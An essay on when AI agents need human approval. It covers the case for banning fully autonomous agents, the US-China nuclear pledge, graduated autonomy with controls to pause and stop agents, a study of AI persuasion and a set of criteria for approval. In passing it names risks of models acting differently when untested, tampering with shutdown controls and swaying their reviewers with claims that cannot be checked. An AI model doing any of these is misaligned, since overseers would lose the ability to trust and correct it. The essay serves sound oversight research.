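"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues for prohibiting systems at the fifth level of autonomy, which can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper examines 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and concludes that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. It finds some benefits in partial autonomy, but no clear benefit in full autonomy to set against its risks. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different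 warning systems.

The best argument for a ban is that it does not depend on a record of good performance. If a system would start a war after one false alarm in 100,000, no realistic trial would reveal this, and every quiet year would make it look safer to remove another check. The 1980 alarm also shows that a useful check requires independent information and enough time to use it, both of which the people involved had.

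However, Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on published research and companies' descriptions of their products, not on measurements of harm. Their levels are also a poor guide to how much harm a program can do. A level-three program whose only tool sends notes in a foreign minister's name might bind a state, and the ban would not cover it. A program that writes and runs its own code on an isolated computer can do much less damage.

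The United States and China have applied a prohibition to a decision rather than a type of software. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never said this before. He also said that neither was about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

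Nuclear use is the clearest case for a fixed rule, since nobody can reverse it and most of the people it would kill have no say in it. But the statement covers only the decision, so software could still detect an attack, estimate its size and narrow the president's options to one, leaving her a few minutes to accept or reject it. The statement also gives neither country a way to check that the other is keeping to it.

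### Relaxing approval in stages

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing AI agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. They recommend requiring human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. At other points, people can supervise the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Operators can relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable.

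The companion report combines this with ways to intervene. People must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must be unable to tamper with these controls. The report describes an IBM framework in which the operator responds to trouble by first slowing the agent's tool requests, then cutting off sensitive resources, and shutting the agent down only in critical cases. Google Cloud has proposed bundling an agent's actions so that someone can undo them together.

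The main advantage of graduated autonomy is that it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. A reviewer can think about each of 20 requests a day, but not each of 2,000. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted them more often. These users seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, although the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

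Relying on a system's track record works poorly for rare disasters. If a system has handled `n` cases without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as about `3/n` (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A thousand cases without a serious mistake are consistent with a rate of one in 333. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the system would need about 30,000 such cases, and a major update to the model could make that record outdated.

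A model may also behave differently when nobody is checking. The Singapore Consensus calls for tests that work even if a model can tell it is being tested. Its companion report says it does not address agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals. Graduated autonomy therefore makes most sense for frequent actions whose errors are small and soon visible, and prohibition for rare actions that could be catastrophic.

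### Advice that persuades

Both approaches focus on what a system does. A third position is that this misplaces the risk, because advice can also cause harmful acts by changing what people choose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this position in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They do not oppose approval steps, but they warn that an AI system with harmful aims could sway the people who audit it.

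The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant:

1. rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100;
2. discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes;
3. rated the proposal again.

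The persuasive AI systems moved opinions about 13 points more than an AI that chatted with other participants about a neutral topic. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses. When 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

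The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

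When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The fading does little to protect an approval step, because a clinician usually clicks "approve" moments after reading the recommendation.

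The study did not test approval steps. The participants were online volunteers, most of them discussing politics, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A physician reviewing a prescription has professional training, can check it against the patient's record, and has more at stake than the pound involved in the study. Knowledge helped a little in the experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

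The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which matters more. The results still suggest that limiting each recommendation to a few claims the reviewer can check would be an easy precaution.

The study undermines the assumption that approval makes a system safe, but the difference between advice and action still matters. If a system persuaded its reviewers to accept 90% of its bad proposals, they would still stop the other 10%, whereas a system acting without approval would carry out all of them.

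### Six criteria

Approval is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The earlier rule for counting a reviewer's errors can be extended to harms of different sizes:

`c × p × H > f × (1 − p) × R + D`

As before, `p` is the system's error rate, `c` is the reviewer's catch rate and `f` is her rate of mistaken overrides. `H` is the lasting harm from a wrong action, `R` is the harm from blocking a correct one, and `D` is the average harm from delaying each case.

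Suppose that 1% of a system's prescriptions are wrong, and that a physician catches 60% of those but also blocks 1% of the correct ones. If a wrong prescription does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, requiring approval is worthwhile if the wait does, on average, less than 0.59 times as much harm per prescription as a mistaken refusal.

Four criteria follow from the formula:

- *Reversibility* determines `H`. If someone can quickly put a mistake right, little lasting harm remains.
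- *Time before effect* limits `c`, because a reviewer cannot catch an error if the effect comes before she can react.
- *Detectability of error* also limits `c`. As the persuasion study suggests, a reader may be unable to recognise a false claim even when she has time.
- *Cost of delay* is `D`, which applies to every case, including those the system got right.

The formula leaves out two more:

- *Who bears the harm.* A patient can accept a risk to herself in return for convenience. A ministry cannot accept one on behalf of another country's fishing crews.
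- *Authority to commit.* Some acts require a particular person's decision, however accurate the software is. Only someone with the power to bind a state can promise something in its name.

The table applies the criteria to five actions that software might prepare or carry out.

| | Routine cable | Public assurance | Robot's reach | Insulin dose | First prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | High: the embassy can send a correction | Low once others rely on it | None after an injury | None, but the pump can reduce the next dose | Partial: the patient can stop, but a reaction may last |
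| Time before effect, once sent or started | Hours or days | None | A fraction of a second | Minutes or more | Hours or days |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the ministry | The state and its neighbours | Anyone within reach | The patient, who chose the pump | The patient |
| Authority to commit | The reporting officer | The minister, or someone with her authority | The employer, through the robot's limits | The patient and her doctor, through the settings | A licensed prescriber |
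| Detectability of error | High for an officer who was at the meeting | High for someone who knows the policy | Too low in the time available | Low until the next readings | Moderate, if the reviewer has the patient's history |
| Cost of delay | Low | Usually low | High | High | Low to moderate |
| *Approval needed* | *By the reporting officer only* | *For every final text* | *For the limits, not each movement* | *For the settings, not each dose* | *For every case until strong evidence supports less* |

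The officer who attended the meeting should check the cable before it is sent. A cable is easy to correct later, but reading it takes only minutes. Requiring her superior's approval too would add little.

The robot and the pump both need limits instead of case-by-case approval. Nobody can react quickly enough to approve a robot's protective stop, and a patient could confirm a single dose of insulin but not 288 a day. But if the pump's software proposed ten times the usual dose, the pump should block it or require her approval.

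Whether a physician should have to approve a first prescription is the hardest case to decide, and it depends on the drug. An acne cream mostly risks irritated skin, so a regulator could reasonably allow spot checks instead of approval of each prescription, after a large trial that included many patients the software should turn away. A blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding, and the patient may not know which of her other medicines make that more likely. A physician should continue to approve each first prescription for a blood thinner, even if the software has an excellent record with creams.

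### Hard cases

Some systems act unless a person objects in time. Diplomats already work this way. NATO, for example, often uses a *silence procedure*, in which a text passes unless a member government objects before a deadline. The procedure works because each government has staff whose job is to read the drafts. Without such staff, silence may mean only that nobody saw the message. Information Age reports that when OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Australia's Medicare about the breach, staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours because they checked that inbox once a day. If an agent had emailed that address to say it would act in 24 hours unless someone objected, it would have acted before anyone read the warning.

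A deadline for approval is acceptable if silence leads to the safer outcome. If a robot can stop safely, it may shut down unless an operator tells it to continue. A ministry's agent should not send an assurance to a neighbouring government merely because the minister hasn't answered.

*Batch approval* saves time but makes it easy to underestimate the risk. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, a batch of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who samples ten of the 50 has a one in five chance of seeing any particular wrong output. Sampling may be good enough for appointment letters, which the clinic can correct. For prescriptions, the software should at least set aside every unusual case for individual review, though the reviewer still depends on the software to identify those cases.

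A doctor can approve actions in advance by issuing a *standing order*, like those under which nurses vaccinate. She has made a real decision if she could predict what the nurses would do under it. By that test, a minister can authorise an agent to send the consulate's opening hours to anyone who asks, but not to "reassure the neighbours as necessary", because she cannot know what it will promise. Software also needs narrower orders than an observant nurse does. An expiry date would make the minister reconsider the order as circumstances change.

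The last difficulty is that an approval step applies only to actions a system proposes, so it cannot catch a warning that the system fails to pass on. Suppose a ministry's software sorts incoming messages and files a neighbouring country's threat to seize a fishing boat under routine correspondence. The software has proposed no action for anyone to approve, and the crew may be in custody before an official reads the message.

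Random checks would find few such failures, so the ministry would learn more by planting test messages it knows are urgent. The ministry should also let the software take easily reversed protective steps without approval, such as telephoning the duty officer. The software should call sparingly, though, because an officer woken every night for no reason will stop answering.

People also fail to escalate. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told Australia, and the agency's staff then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. With its real-time alarm in place, OpenAI took no more than 48 hours to tell the New South Wales government about another case of improper access, Infobae reports.
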